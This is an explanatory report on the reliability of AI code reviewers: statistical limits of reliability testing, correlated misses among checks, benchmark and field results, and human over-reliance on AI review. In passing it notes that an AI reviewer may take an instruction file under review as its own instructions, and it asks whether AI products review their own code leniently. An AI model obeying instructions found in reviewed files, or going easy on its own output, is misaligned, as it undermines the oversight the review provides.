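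If each hour of operation counts as a trial, showing this rate at 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives about 115,000 years because it requires only even odds. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, uses a stricter target of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. A single copy of software meeting that target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would come after 114 years on average.

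Developers also fix the faults they find, which lowers the failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to this decline using data from six programs and calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down so much because developers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

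A vendor can test a code reviewer faster by running thousands of reviews in parallel. Butler and Finelli accept that speed helps. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their target takes only 1.3 years of testing. But somebody must also know the right answer to every test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) review the progress since their earlier paper. They observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt is now about the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each result is correct. For a code reviewer, the oracle is a list of the real faults in each test change. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, the test cannot support a claim of one miss in a million.

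Some engineers object to using failure rates for software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that hardware wears out at random, while software fails because of flaws in its design. She argues that treating software failures as random is technically infeasible and distracts from finding those flaws. Butler and Finelli agree that software doesn't wear out, but they argue that its failures are unpredictable because the inputs that trigger its flaws arrive unpredictably. Khlaaf is right that a rate won't help anyone find the flaw. Still, it is hard to see how a team could decide which of two methods leaves less risk without some estimate of probability, and Littlewood and Strigini defend probabilities on similar grounds.

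### What safety engineers add to testing

Aircraft fly with software that has had less than 340,000 years of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain how engineers justify this. The engineers describe the environment the system will work in, look for ways it could cause harm, and write requirements that rule those out. Then they check the software against its specification, mainly with code reviews, static analysis and tests. Because they understand how the software works, they can reason about inputs they never tried.

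Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that resulted from a failure to check the software against its specification. They trace the software-related failures to faulty requirements. In their example, the designers of MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX function that pushed the aircraft's nose down, had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

Analysis of this kind also makes a short test stronger evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this has a limit. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should expect only even odds of another 1,000 failure-free hours. To conclude from the same test that the software will probably run for a million hours, an engineer must have more or less believed it beforehand, and that belief needs a sound basis. A good record on earlier projects is a weak basis. If a development method has succeeded ten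 times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, their formula (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) still gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will fall short.

Engineers can also gather evidence by releasing software in stages, using the failure-free hours from each stage to justify a somewhat larger one. This works less well for a medical pump than for a dashboard because patients are exposed to the early versions.

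Assurance depends mainly on understanding how the software works, and engineers lack that understanding of language models. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers must therefore rely on methods such as random testing and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, which give very low confidence. Testing is worst at finding rare defects, and in a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they add that language models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects", which further training and better prompts can only partly remove.

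Their remedy is to check the model from outside with what they call a guard, preferably something simple enough to assure by ordinary means. On the infusion pump, a small separate program could stop the motor whenever the flow exceeded a safe limit for the drug. It would stop the thousandfold overdose regardless of what the AI reviewer had missed, though it wouldn't detect a dose that was too small.

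Bloomfield and Rushby accept that valid statistical testing may be enough by itself for uses of AI with modest risk, but they do not think the usual AI benchmarks qualify.

### When the model keeps changing

A test is valid only if the trials resemble real use, the tool stays the same, and somebody recognises a failure when it happens.

When a vendor updates its language model, the tool is no longer the one the team tested, so the team has to test again, just as it would for tool qualification. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about a much smaller change, the repair of a single bug. A bad repair can add a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the software. They think the team can regain full confidence only by running the repaired version for a long time without a failure.

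A team that finds ten serious faults a month in its own changes would need two and a half years to collect the 300 trials for a 1% claim, and the vendor will have replaced the model long before then. It is well worth saving the faulty changes and running the reviewer on the whole set again after every update. This might take an hour, and it would quickly show whether the update had made the reviewer much worse.

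But a saved set of faults gradually stops resembling real use. Programmers move on to other parts of the code, and AI agents, whose mistakes may differ from people's, write a growing share of the changes. If the team adjusts its prompt until the reviewer finds every saved fault, a perfect score is weak evidence that it will find new ones.

Failures are easy to recognise in a planned test because the team knows where the faults are. In daily use, a year without complaints may only mean that nobody has noticed the faults the tool missed.

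The formula still works when the model's answers vary from run to run, provided *p* is the average over many changes and many runs. But running 30 changes ten times each doesn't give the team 300 trials, because those runs cover only 30 different faults.

### Several imperfect checks

Most teams have more than one check, and several poor checks can together make a fairly good one. Suppose the AI reviewer misses 40% of serious faults, the human reviewer misses 50% and the automated tests miss 30% (these figures are invented). If the three fail independently, the share of serious faults that all three miss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06. Out of 100 such faults, the AI misses 40, the human misses 20 of those 40, and the tests miss 6 of those 20.

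Now suppose that all three tend to miss the same faults. In the worst case, the 50 faults that the human misses and the 40 that the AI misses both include all 30 that get past the tests. Neither reviewer then catches anything the tests missed, and all 30 faults reach users, five times as many as before.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because some faults are harder than others for everyone to catch. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about programs that separate teams write to do the same job. Even if the teams never communicate, one program's failure on an input suggests that the input is difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

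A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let half of the faults be easy and half hard, with these miss rates:

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Human reviewer | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Automated tests | 5% | 55% | 30% |
| All three | 0.1% | 31% | about 15% |

The averages are the same as before, and the checks are independent within each group. Yet together they miss about 15% of faults instead of 6%, and nearly all the missed faults are hard ones.

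Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 versions written and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Critics have disputed how far such experiments apply to other software, although Butler and Finelli report that later experiments reached the same conclusion.

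At failure rates as low as aviation's, nobody can confirm by testing that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. The real rate might be once in ten million hours, a thousand times worse, and a century of testing would most likely not reveal the difference.

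Code review is easier to study because its miss rates are high. A team can plant 100 faults in realistic changes, send the changes through every check, and count how many faults go undetected. This measures the combined miss rate directly, so the team doesn't have to assume that human and AI reviewers miss faults independently. The people reviewing the changes must not know which ones contain planted faults, and the team must remove the faults before release.

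### The same miss rate, two different losses

A combined miss rate becomes a loss once the team knows how many faults there are and what each one costs:

expected loss per year = serious faults proposed per year × share that every check misses × average cost of a missed fault

This example uses a 15% miss rate for both repositories, again with invented costs. The dashboard's programmers submit changes containing 50 serious faults a year, and seven or eight get through. If each costs $2,000 in repairs and poor decisions, the expected loss is $15,000 a year. Without the AI reviewer, the human reviewer and the tests in the table would miss 22.5% of faults, for a loss of $22,500. The tool therefore saves about $7,500 a year, which is also a rough ceiling on what the team should spend each year on evidence about it. Within that limit, the team can easily justify an afternoon of testing with some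 planted faults, but not a campaign of 3,000 trials.

Suppose that two changes proposed for the pump's software each year contain a fault that could cause an overdose. If review misses the same 15% of faults, one gets through about every three years. If each of those kills five patients before the manufacturer can withdraw the software, and each death is counted as a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $15 million a year, a thousand times the dashboard's.

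The pump's figure would fall to $15,000 only if the checks together missed no more than 0.015% of dangerous faults. By the formula, showing this at 95% confidence requires the checks to catch all of about 20,000 dangerous faults. Because only two arise a year, the team would have to invent nearly all of them and then argue that invented faults resemble real ones.

Suppose the team does all this, and there is still a 5% chance that the test was invalid and the true miss rate is 15% after all. That possibility alone adds $750,000 a year to the expected loss, fifty times the target. More trials of the same kind would not help, because the doubt is about whether such trials are valid. The doubt is realistic. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough are "so often wrong".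 A guard on the pump's motor helps because it works even if the test was flawed.

The expected loss is also an average that no actual year matches. The dashboard loses the company a few thousand dollars every couple of months, and a good quarter can make up for a bad one. The pump does no harm in most years, but then in one year five people die, and savings from the other years do not compensate them. It would be a mistake to treat two products alike because their expected losses are equal when one makes frequent small errors and the other makes a rare fatal one.

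Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone detects it, and whether recovery is possible. One of their examples of irreversible harm is the loss of secret information, which could happen even on the dashboard. If a missed fault makes customers' records public, the programmer can revert the change within minutes, but anyone who copied the records will still have them.

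## How reliably do AI reviewers find faults?

The calculations above used an invented miss rate of 40% for the AI reviewer. Published tests on ordinary code imply miss rates from 28% to 92%, depending on the tool and how the researchers tested it.

There are three common measures of a reviewer's performance. A benchmark counts how many known faults the tool reports in a set of code changes. A field study counts how many of the tool's comments developers act on. The third measure, and the one a team cares about most, is the number of faults that get past every check and reach users.

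People often confuse the share of a tool's comments that developers act on with the share of faults the tool finds. If a tool posted only ten comments a year and developers acted on seven, it would score 70% on the first measure while missing nearly every fault. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, but that the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects.

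### Tests with known faults

To build a benchmark, researchers usually start with a bug that somebody has already fixed. They find the lines the fix altered, use the repository's history to trace the change that introduced those lines, and ask the AI to review that change.

Pereira and colleagues tested AI reviewers on bugs from open-source Python projects. Their main test set had 174 changes, each with one known defect. The best systems, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. They did better on more severe defects, with GPT-5.2 finding 45.8% of the high-severity ones and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. However, these systems worked from the edited lines and could not explore the repository or run code, so they were weaker than current products.

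In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested stronger reviewers on a benchmark called CRBugBench. Each reviewer received a copy of the repository without its later history, had restricted internet access, and got no hint that the change contained a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three language models judged whether any of the top five matched the known bug. Claude Opus 5, running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, found 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 open-source changes. Claude Opus 4.6, which is only five months older, found 47.7%. The results stop at July 2026, so the newest models may well do better.

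Half of these bugs came from comments that human reviewers made before the merge, and the other half from reports after it. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. The second figure is more relevant to a team whose people already review carefully, because these bugs had got past people. It is encouraging that the tool found most of them. But its miss rate rose from about 20% to 36%, which is what one would expect if some faults are hard for people and models alike. (The researchers collected the two groups in different ways, which may account for some of the gap.)

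Scores fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from a large company's private repositories. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can confirm only by knowing the wider project. This code also can't have been in the models' training data, which may have included some of the open-source projects and even the fixes. A company with private code can therefore expect lower scores than the headline figure, and the researchers recommend that it build a test from its own past bugs.

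Several tools together find more faults than one does, but the gain is smaller than one might hope. The c-CRAB benchmark turns human review comments into automated tests and checks whether a coding agent that follows the AI's review can pass them. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that single tools score 20–32% and four tools together score 41.5%. If each of the four found at least 20% of the problems and they failed independently, together they would find at least 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). The tools must therefore miss many of the same problems.

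All these tests include only faults that somebody eventually noticed, and their labels contain errors. When the CRBugBench researchers checked 40 of their bugs by hand, they accepted 37 as real bugs that a reviewer could have detected. That is accurate enough to measure a miss rate of 28% but not one of 0.1%. A reviewer also gets full credit for one correct finding among its top five, even if the other four are false alarms.

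The overall scores are also weak evidence of how well a tool finds security holes. In Pereira and colleagues' main test set, 82.8% of the defects are structural bugs, meaning errors in the program's logic. A tool could do well on these and still overlook a missing permission check. A team that wants to rely on an AI reviewer for security should plant security holes in realistic changes and count how many it reports.

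### What developers do with the comments

The largest field study here covers 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 public Python repositories on GitHub. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked the discussion as resolved. Other studies define the measure differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable:

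| Reviewer | Comments resolved | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, on GitHub | 72.9% | Someone marked the discussion as resolved |
| Cursor, on GitHub | 67.2% | The same |
| Codex, on GitHub | 54.8% | The same |
| OpenAI's internal reviewer | 52.7% | The author changed the code in response |
| Google's AutoCommenter | about 40% | The tool no longer made the comment after later edits |

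The Google estimate comes from *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), which warns that an unrelated edit can also make a comment disappear. The OpenAI figure is from Trębacz. An earlier result of 73.8%, from a deployment at the appliance maker Beko, is close to Copilot's.

Copilot's lead over Cursor and Codex doesn't show that it finds more faults. Only 18.1% of its resolved comments concerned functional defects (code that does the wrong thing or lacks something it needs), compared with about 88% for Cursor and Codex. Another 19.8% of Copilot's resolved comments were about documentation, and developers can accept a suggestion to reword an explanation without much thought. Presentation also matters, since developers accepted 75.5% of the comments that came with a ready-made edit and 64.6% of those without one.

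Some of the unresolved comments were useful as well. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that in 114 the developer had accepted the advice without marking the discussion as resolved. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the AI was wrong. But only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments got a reply, so nobody knows why developers passed over the rest.

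*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026), presented at the Mining Software Repositories conference, examined how often teams merged changes written by AI coding agents. Teams merged 45.20% of the 281 changes that only review bots had commented on, compared with 68.37% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The researchers blame noisy feedback, since in 60.2% of the abandoned bot-only changes, at most 30% of the comments contained words associated with serious problems, such as crashes or security holes.

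This is weak evidence about the reviewers. If no person comments on a change, it may be because nobody wanted it, and it would probably be abandoned whatever the bot wrote. The researchers did not score the comments on merged changes, and those comments might have been just as noisy. Judging by their names, several of the bots are conventional security scanners. The merge rate also doesn't measure fault-finding, because a reviewer that correctly reported a fatal flaw in every bad change would lower it.

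Ericsson asked nine of its developers for their opinions of the tool that Ramesh and colleagues had built, which they used in their daily work for fifteen days. Four said it saved them time. Two used it regularly, five sometimes, and two only once. They complained that it explained the code instead of criticising it, raised irrelevant points or got facts wrong. The tool used models from the Llama 2 generation, so these opinions are mainly of historical interest.

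Ramesh and colleagues put bugs into 15 snippets of code, and the model found bugs in every one, but they note that these were logical errors that were relatively easy to catch. Despite this result, more than half of the tool's users were not convinced that it saved time.

### Does a resolved comment mean a repaired fault?

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that it does not. In his example, a function should reject any quantity of zero or less, and a reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The code then goes through four edits:

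1. The author reformats the line. The comment now refers to text that has changed, but the function still accepts −3.
2. The author blocks negative numbers but forgets zero. The reviewer's example now works, and the fault is only half repaired.
3. The author moves the check into a separate helper function and gets it right.
4. Somebody edits the helper, and the function accepts zero again.

Only the third version is correct. If someone marks the discussion as resolved at any point, it can stay that way through the fourth.

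Alenezi wrote small Python programs with 12 kinds of fault, generated 441 histories of edits like these, and tested several ways to decide whether a fault was gone. Treating a comment as resolved once the commented lines had changed gave the wrong answer in 460 (73%) of the 631 cases where the fault was still present. Running the reviewer's own example after every edit gave the wrong answer in 37% of such cases, mostly because of partial repairs. Running three tests instead of one reduced this to 11%.

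Alenezi designed the histories to contain these failures, so the percentages do not estimate how often they happen on GitHub. A person who reads the new code before marking a discussion as resolved should also do better than a rule that only looks for changed lines. Whatever the true percentages are, a resolution rate measures what people did with the comments, and some of the faults those comments identified will still be in the code.

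A team can guard against returning faults with little effort by asking for a few automated tests with each serious repair. CI runs these tests again on every later change, so they can catch the fault if it comes back. In Alenezi's study, repeating three tests caught 80.4% of the faults that returned, while checking only until the first success caught none.

### Faults that reach users

Counting the faults that get through would be better, but it is hard to do. Trębacz reports that OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes, which is consistent with the reviewer helping. But she gives no figure and no comparison with similar changes that the tool did not review. The models that write OpenAI's code were also improving, which alone could have reduced the number of bugs.

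A team could get a fairer comparison by switching the reviewer on for a random half of its changes and counting the bugs later traced to each half. The sales dashboard has too few faults for this. In the invented figures used earlier, its programmers' proposed changes contain 50 serious faults a year, so about 25 would fall in each half. About four would get through with the AI reviewer and five or six without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment would suit a company with thousands of faults a year, if it carefully records incidents and reverts. It would still count only the faults that somebody noticed.

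### Misses against false alarms

Every AI reviewer has to balance recall, the share of real faults that it reports, against precision, the share of its reports that are real faults. A tool that reports anything slightly suspicious has high recall but low precision, and one that reports only clear faults has the opposite. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-round reviews, the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 reported cautiously and had consistently low recall. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 balanced the two more evenly and did better overall.

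Precision also depends on how common faults are, so the same tool will seem less reliable to a team that makes fewer of them. Suppose 10 out of 100 changes contain a serious fault, and the tool reports 7 of them but also raises false alarms on 27 of the 90 clean changes. Then 7 of its 34 warnings are real, or about one in five. If a more careful team puts serious faults in only 2 out of 100 changes, about one in 22 of the same tool's warnings will be real.

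False alarms can also take a while to dismiss because they sound plausible. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI review comments at the software company Atlassian, describes an edit that changed only how a program waits for a user's details to load. The AI warned of SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a program's input, although the edit did not touch any database command. A developer who knows the code might see the mistake at once, but a newcomer might spend half an hour looking for the vulnerability. The researchers used a second model to detect such comments. It had a precision and recall of 85% and cost about a cent per check, so a filter like this can remove many false alarms, but not all.

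OpenAI chose to give up some recall for precision. Trębacz explains that people bypass a noisy or slow tool, and a tool that nobody uses catches nothing. She describes the aim as choosing findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A finding is therefore worth posting if the probability that it is correct is greater than (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*), where *S* is the cost saved, *V* is the cost of checking and *F* is the cost of a false alarm.

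Suppose that, for the dashboard, checking a finding costs $10 of a developer's time and a false alarm costs another $20 in distraction. A comment about a confusing variable name might save $15, so the tool should post it only if it is at least 86% likely to be right. A serious fault costs $2,000, but the human reviewer and the tests would catch most of these anyway, so a warning saves perhaps $450 on average. The tool should therefore post the warning if it is at least about 6% likely to be right.

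Taken literally, this means the team should accept about 15 false alarms for every serious fault. Few developers would keep reading such a tool's comments. The formula is right for a single finding, but it treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, when each one also makes the developer less likely to read the next warning. The main danger of a noisy tool is that developers stop reading its warnings, including the correct ones, which is a good reason to set the threshold well above the calculated value.

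The infusion pump's team has more reason to accept false alarms, because a missed fault could kill someone. An engineer could review the doubtful findings separately, so that the team doesn't overlook the likely ones. OpenAI similarly tolerates more false alarms when it uses automated checks to train models that write code. It tries to catch as many mistakes as possible there, since false alarms don't interrupt a developer's work.

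Teams can adjust the balance between false alarms and misses with written instructions. Trębacz describes settings that range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. OpenAI had already made this balance adjustable in CriticGPT, a 2024 model for criticising code, by varying how aggressively it searched for problems. A better tool can also reduce both kinds of error, as happened at OpenAI with access to the whole repository and the ability to run code.

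### Which faults AI reviewers miss

On CRBugBench, the reviewers did worse on large changes that mixed several kinds of edit, and on bugs they could find only by reasoning about distant parts of the code. On the pump, for example, an edit that changes the units in the dosing function might be correct by itself but break an alarm module that still expects the old units. The reviewers also missed more of the less severe bugs and more of the non-functional ones, such as slow performance.

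Some of these misses may come from how the reviewers work. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and even Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. Prompts that encouraged more exploration improved results by up to 5.8% and raised costs by 10%. Using several agents improved results by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much, so a team should probably try a better prompt first.

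AI reviewers also have trouble judging whether code does what its developer intended. In some cases, they accepted a misleading description or code comment. If a developer writes that a dashboard change already excludes refunds, and it doesn't, the AI may not check. They can also mistake intentional choices for faults. In 112 discussions, developers told the AI that the code it had criticised was deliberate.

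Many coding conventions are unwritten. GA technologies, a Japanese company, turns its reviewers' past comments into written rules for an AI reviewer called Kleene. Before drafting a rule, the system hides the human comment and gives a model up to three attempts to make the same point unaided. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model failed every time for 627 of 974 comment threads. The company had mostly selected these threads because they seemed worth turning into rules, so the model would probably do better on ordinary comments.

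Writing the conventions down helps only some of the time. Of 464 rules that had a chance to apply during 65 days of use, 94 led to a comment with a recorded code change. Some of the other 370 may never have been relevant to a change.

AI reviewers scored lowest in the study by Yang, He and Zhou, which tested them on the instruction files that teams write for AI agents. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns about changes to such files. OpenCode, running DeepSeek-v4-pro, raised 3.9% of these concerns, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 1.3%.

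The AI reviewers did best when they could check a statement against the code or a known fact. They almost never questioned whether a rule was worth having. Claude Code matched one of the 146 complaints that an instruction was trivial, and the other two tools matched none. All three missed all 38 complaints about references to things that had never existed in the project, and OpenCode once praised a file for a reference that a human reviewer had identified as false. No tool matched more than one of the 38 security concerns.

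The same kinds of tool do far better on ordinary code, so these figures should not be applied to it. The scoring was strict, and many of the concerns were matters of judgement, so another human reviewer might have disagreed with them. Still, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, so most were more than personal preferences.

Instruction files also have no compiler or test suite to catch mistakes, and an AI reviewer may load a file as its own instructions while reviewing it. A team that uses an AI reviewer should therefore have a person review any change to the files that instruct the AI.

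## Do human reviewers catch what the tool misses?

The case for calling an advisory AI reviewer low-risk depends on a person reading each change as carefully as they would without the tool. If people read only the lines the tool comments on, a fault it misses will probably get through, even though a person approved the change.

Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where people overlook a problem that the tool did not flag. In code review, a developer can check a wrong comment, but has no comment to prompt a check when the tool misses a fault.

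Developers seem to guard mainly against wrong comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, and 89% of the 1,202 who answered a question about AI comments said they check whether the comments are valid. This check is useful for catching false alarms, but it doesn't find problems the tool missed.

### An experiment with planted faults

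*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on omissions. The researchers recruited 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, to each review up to three small Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch or a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 issues in these programs, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors, but avoided anything too obvious, such as a bug that crashes the program.

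The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. Each developer was meant to review a different program in each condition. In one condition, developers worked without AI. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a perfect review, with a comment on every planted issue. The researchers had written these comments and asked ChatGPT to rephrase them, but told the developers that a tool had produced the review.

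| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review the developer started from (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues the developer kept from it (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the developer's final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
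| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average. (The averages in the table give 81%. The higher figure may be an average of each reviewer's own percentage.)

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, yet developers who started from those reviews ended up with no more of them than developers did when they started from scratch. If developers find 50% on their own and GPT-4 had searched independently of them, together they should have found roughly 71% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42).

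The extra issues in the AI-assisted reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional issues an average of 1.6. GPT-4 missed a planted fault that made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. This mistake is much like the missing unit conversion on the dashboard and the pump.

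Developers with GPT-4's review also concentrated on the places it pointed to. Their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the reviews written without AI. Some of this narrowing occurred because people who kept the same GPT-4 comments marked the same lines. But developers with GPT-4's review also added fewer issues of their own, about 4.7 per review compared with 7.7, although GPT-4 had already reported some that they would have found themselves.

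The disappointing 50% has two possible explanations. The developers may have stopped searching elsewhere, which is what Tufano and colleagues believe. Or GPT-4 may have found the same easy faults that people find, in which case the total would have stayed near 50% however hard the developers searched. Both may be true, and the experiment cannot fully separate them. It was also small, and the published estimates are compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted issue.

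The AI-assisted reviews did not save time either. They took longer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even a perfect AI review takes time to read and check against the code. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that changes at Beko also took longer to close with automated review.

### Would a better model change the result?

GPT-4 is long out of date, the programs were tiny by commercial standards, and the developers may never have used such a tool before. There appears to be no direct replication with a newer model. Yang and colleagues, who warned against over-trust in October 2026, still cite what seems to be this experiment.

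The number of faults GPT-4 found is weak evidence about current tools. The perfect review is more useful because it shows how reviewers behave when their tool is better than any that exists. They kept essentially every comment and did not finish sooner. They also added more than five issues of their own, so they had not stopped reading.

Reviewers' attention is also uneven without AI. Tufano and colleagues describe *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were more likely to spot bugs in the files they inspected first. They also describe an experiment in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped reviewers find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. So directing reviewers' attention can help if it leads them to look for the right thing.

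Over-reliance does less harm when the model is better. Reviewers who looked only where the tool pointed would miss 58% of the planted issues with GPT-4's reviews. They would miss 28% of bugs with a tool that finds 72%, as Claude Opus 5 did on open-source code. The unaided developers in the experiment missed more than that, although the two tests are too different for a close comparison. The dashboard team could therefore rely on the tool too much and still catch more bugs than it would without the tool.

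The pump team could not, because 28% of dangerous faults is far too many, and the human reviewer is there to catch them. A better tool may also make these faults harder to catch, since a reviewer who rarely finds anything extra has less reason to keep looking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people tended to skip their own verification, especially under a heavy mental load.

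### Are developers too trusting or too suspicious?

Other evidence seems to contradict the idea that people trust AI too much. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about changes written by people and by AI. About 65% said they start with less trust in AI-written changes, and 61% said they require more evidence for them. When part of a change probably works but cannot be verified in time, 19.4% would block the change if a person wrote it, and 43.9% would block it if AI did. Repository records are consistent with the survey. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations and reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds over AI-written code than over human-written code.

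However, these results are about AI-written code, while the Tufano experiment is about AI as the reviewer. A developer can distrust AI-written code and still look for problems only where an AI reviewer has left comments. The survey also relies on self-reports, and its questions about human-written changes always came first, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

An eye-tracking experiment shows why self-reports should be treated with caution. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners to review four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

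Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) to their time on a complex 25-line passage. Many said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in steps of the same length as without the label, which suggests they had not read it in finer detail. Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found more bugs. They cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped.

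In another experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Rahman et al., 2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept small revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that result generalizes, warning people about AI will help less than giving them code they can understand.

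Even suspicious reviewers can't catch problems in changes they never open. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written changes in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. Human participants often gave instructions to an agent instead of evaluating the code themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines have fallen in AI developers' public repositories, on both AI-written and other changes. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, although cleaner code would also lead to fewer comments.

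*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI as the reviewer at WirelessCar, a Swedish connected-car company. Ten developers each reviewed two of the company's real changes. The AI began one review with a summary and a list of concerns, and in the other it only answered questions. The researchers kept the AI passive in the second mode partly because of the Tufano result.

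Developers generally preferred the AI to review first, especially on large changes and in unfamiliar code. They disagreed about whether this would lead them to miss issues. One expected to concentrate on the AI's suggestions and perhaps miss something else. Another saw "no real harm" as long as people could opt out, and a third guessed that a team missing ten issues today might miss two with the tool. The researchers did not count faults, so we don't know who was right. The stronger preference for AI-first review in unfamiliar code is worrying, because that is where developers are least able to notice what the AI has missed.

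### When AI reviews AI-written code

If AI both writes and reviews a change, a human reader may be the only check that does not depend on a language model. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million public changes made by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. AI reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number of these AI-reviewed changes rose from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. These are minimum counts, because the method only detects agents that leave a recognisable signature. People may also have reviewed many of these changes.

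In most cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot-written changes that received an AI review. There is no obvious sign that products review their own code less strictly. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q each left 58–65% more comments per change on their own code than on code from other products. But a small share of changes with very high comment counts accounts for most of that gap, and the two groups of changes may differ in size and language. More comments also don't show that the reviewer found more faults.

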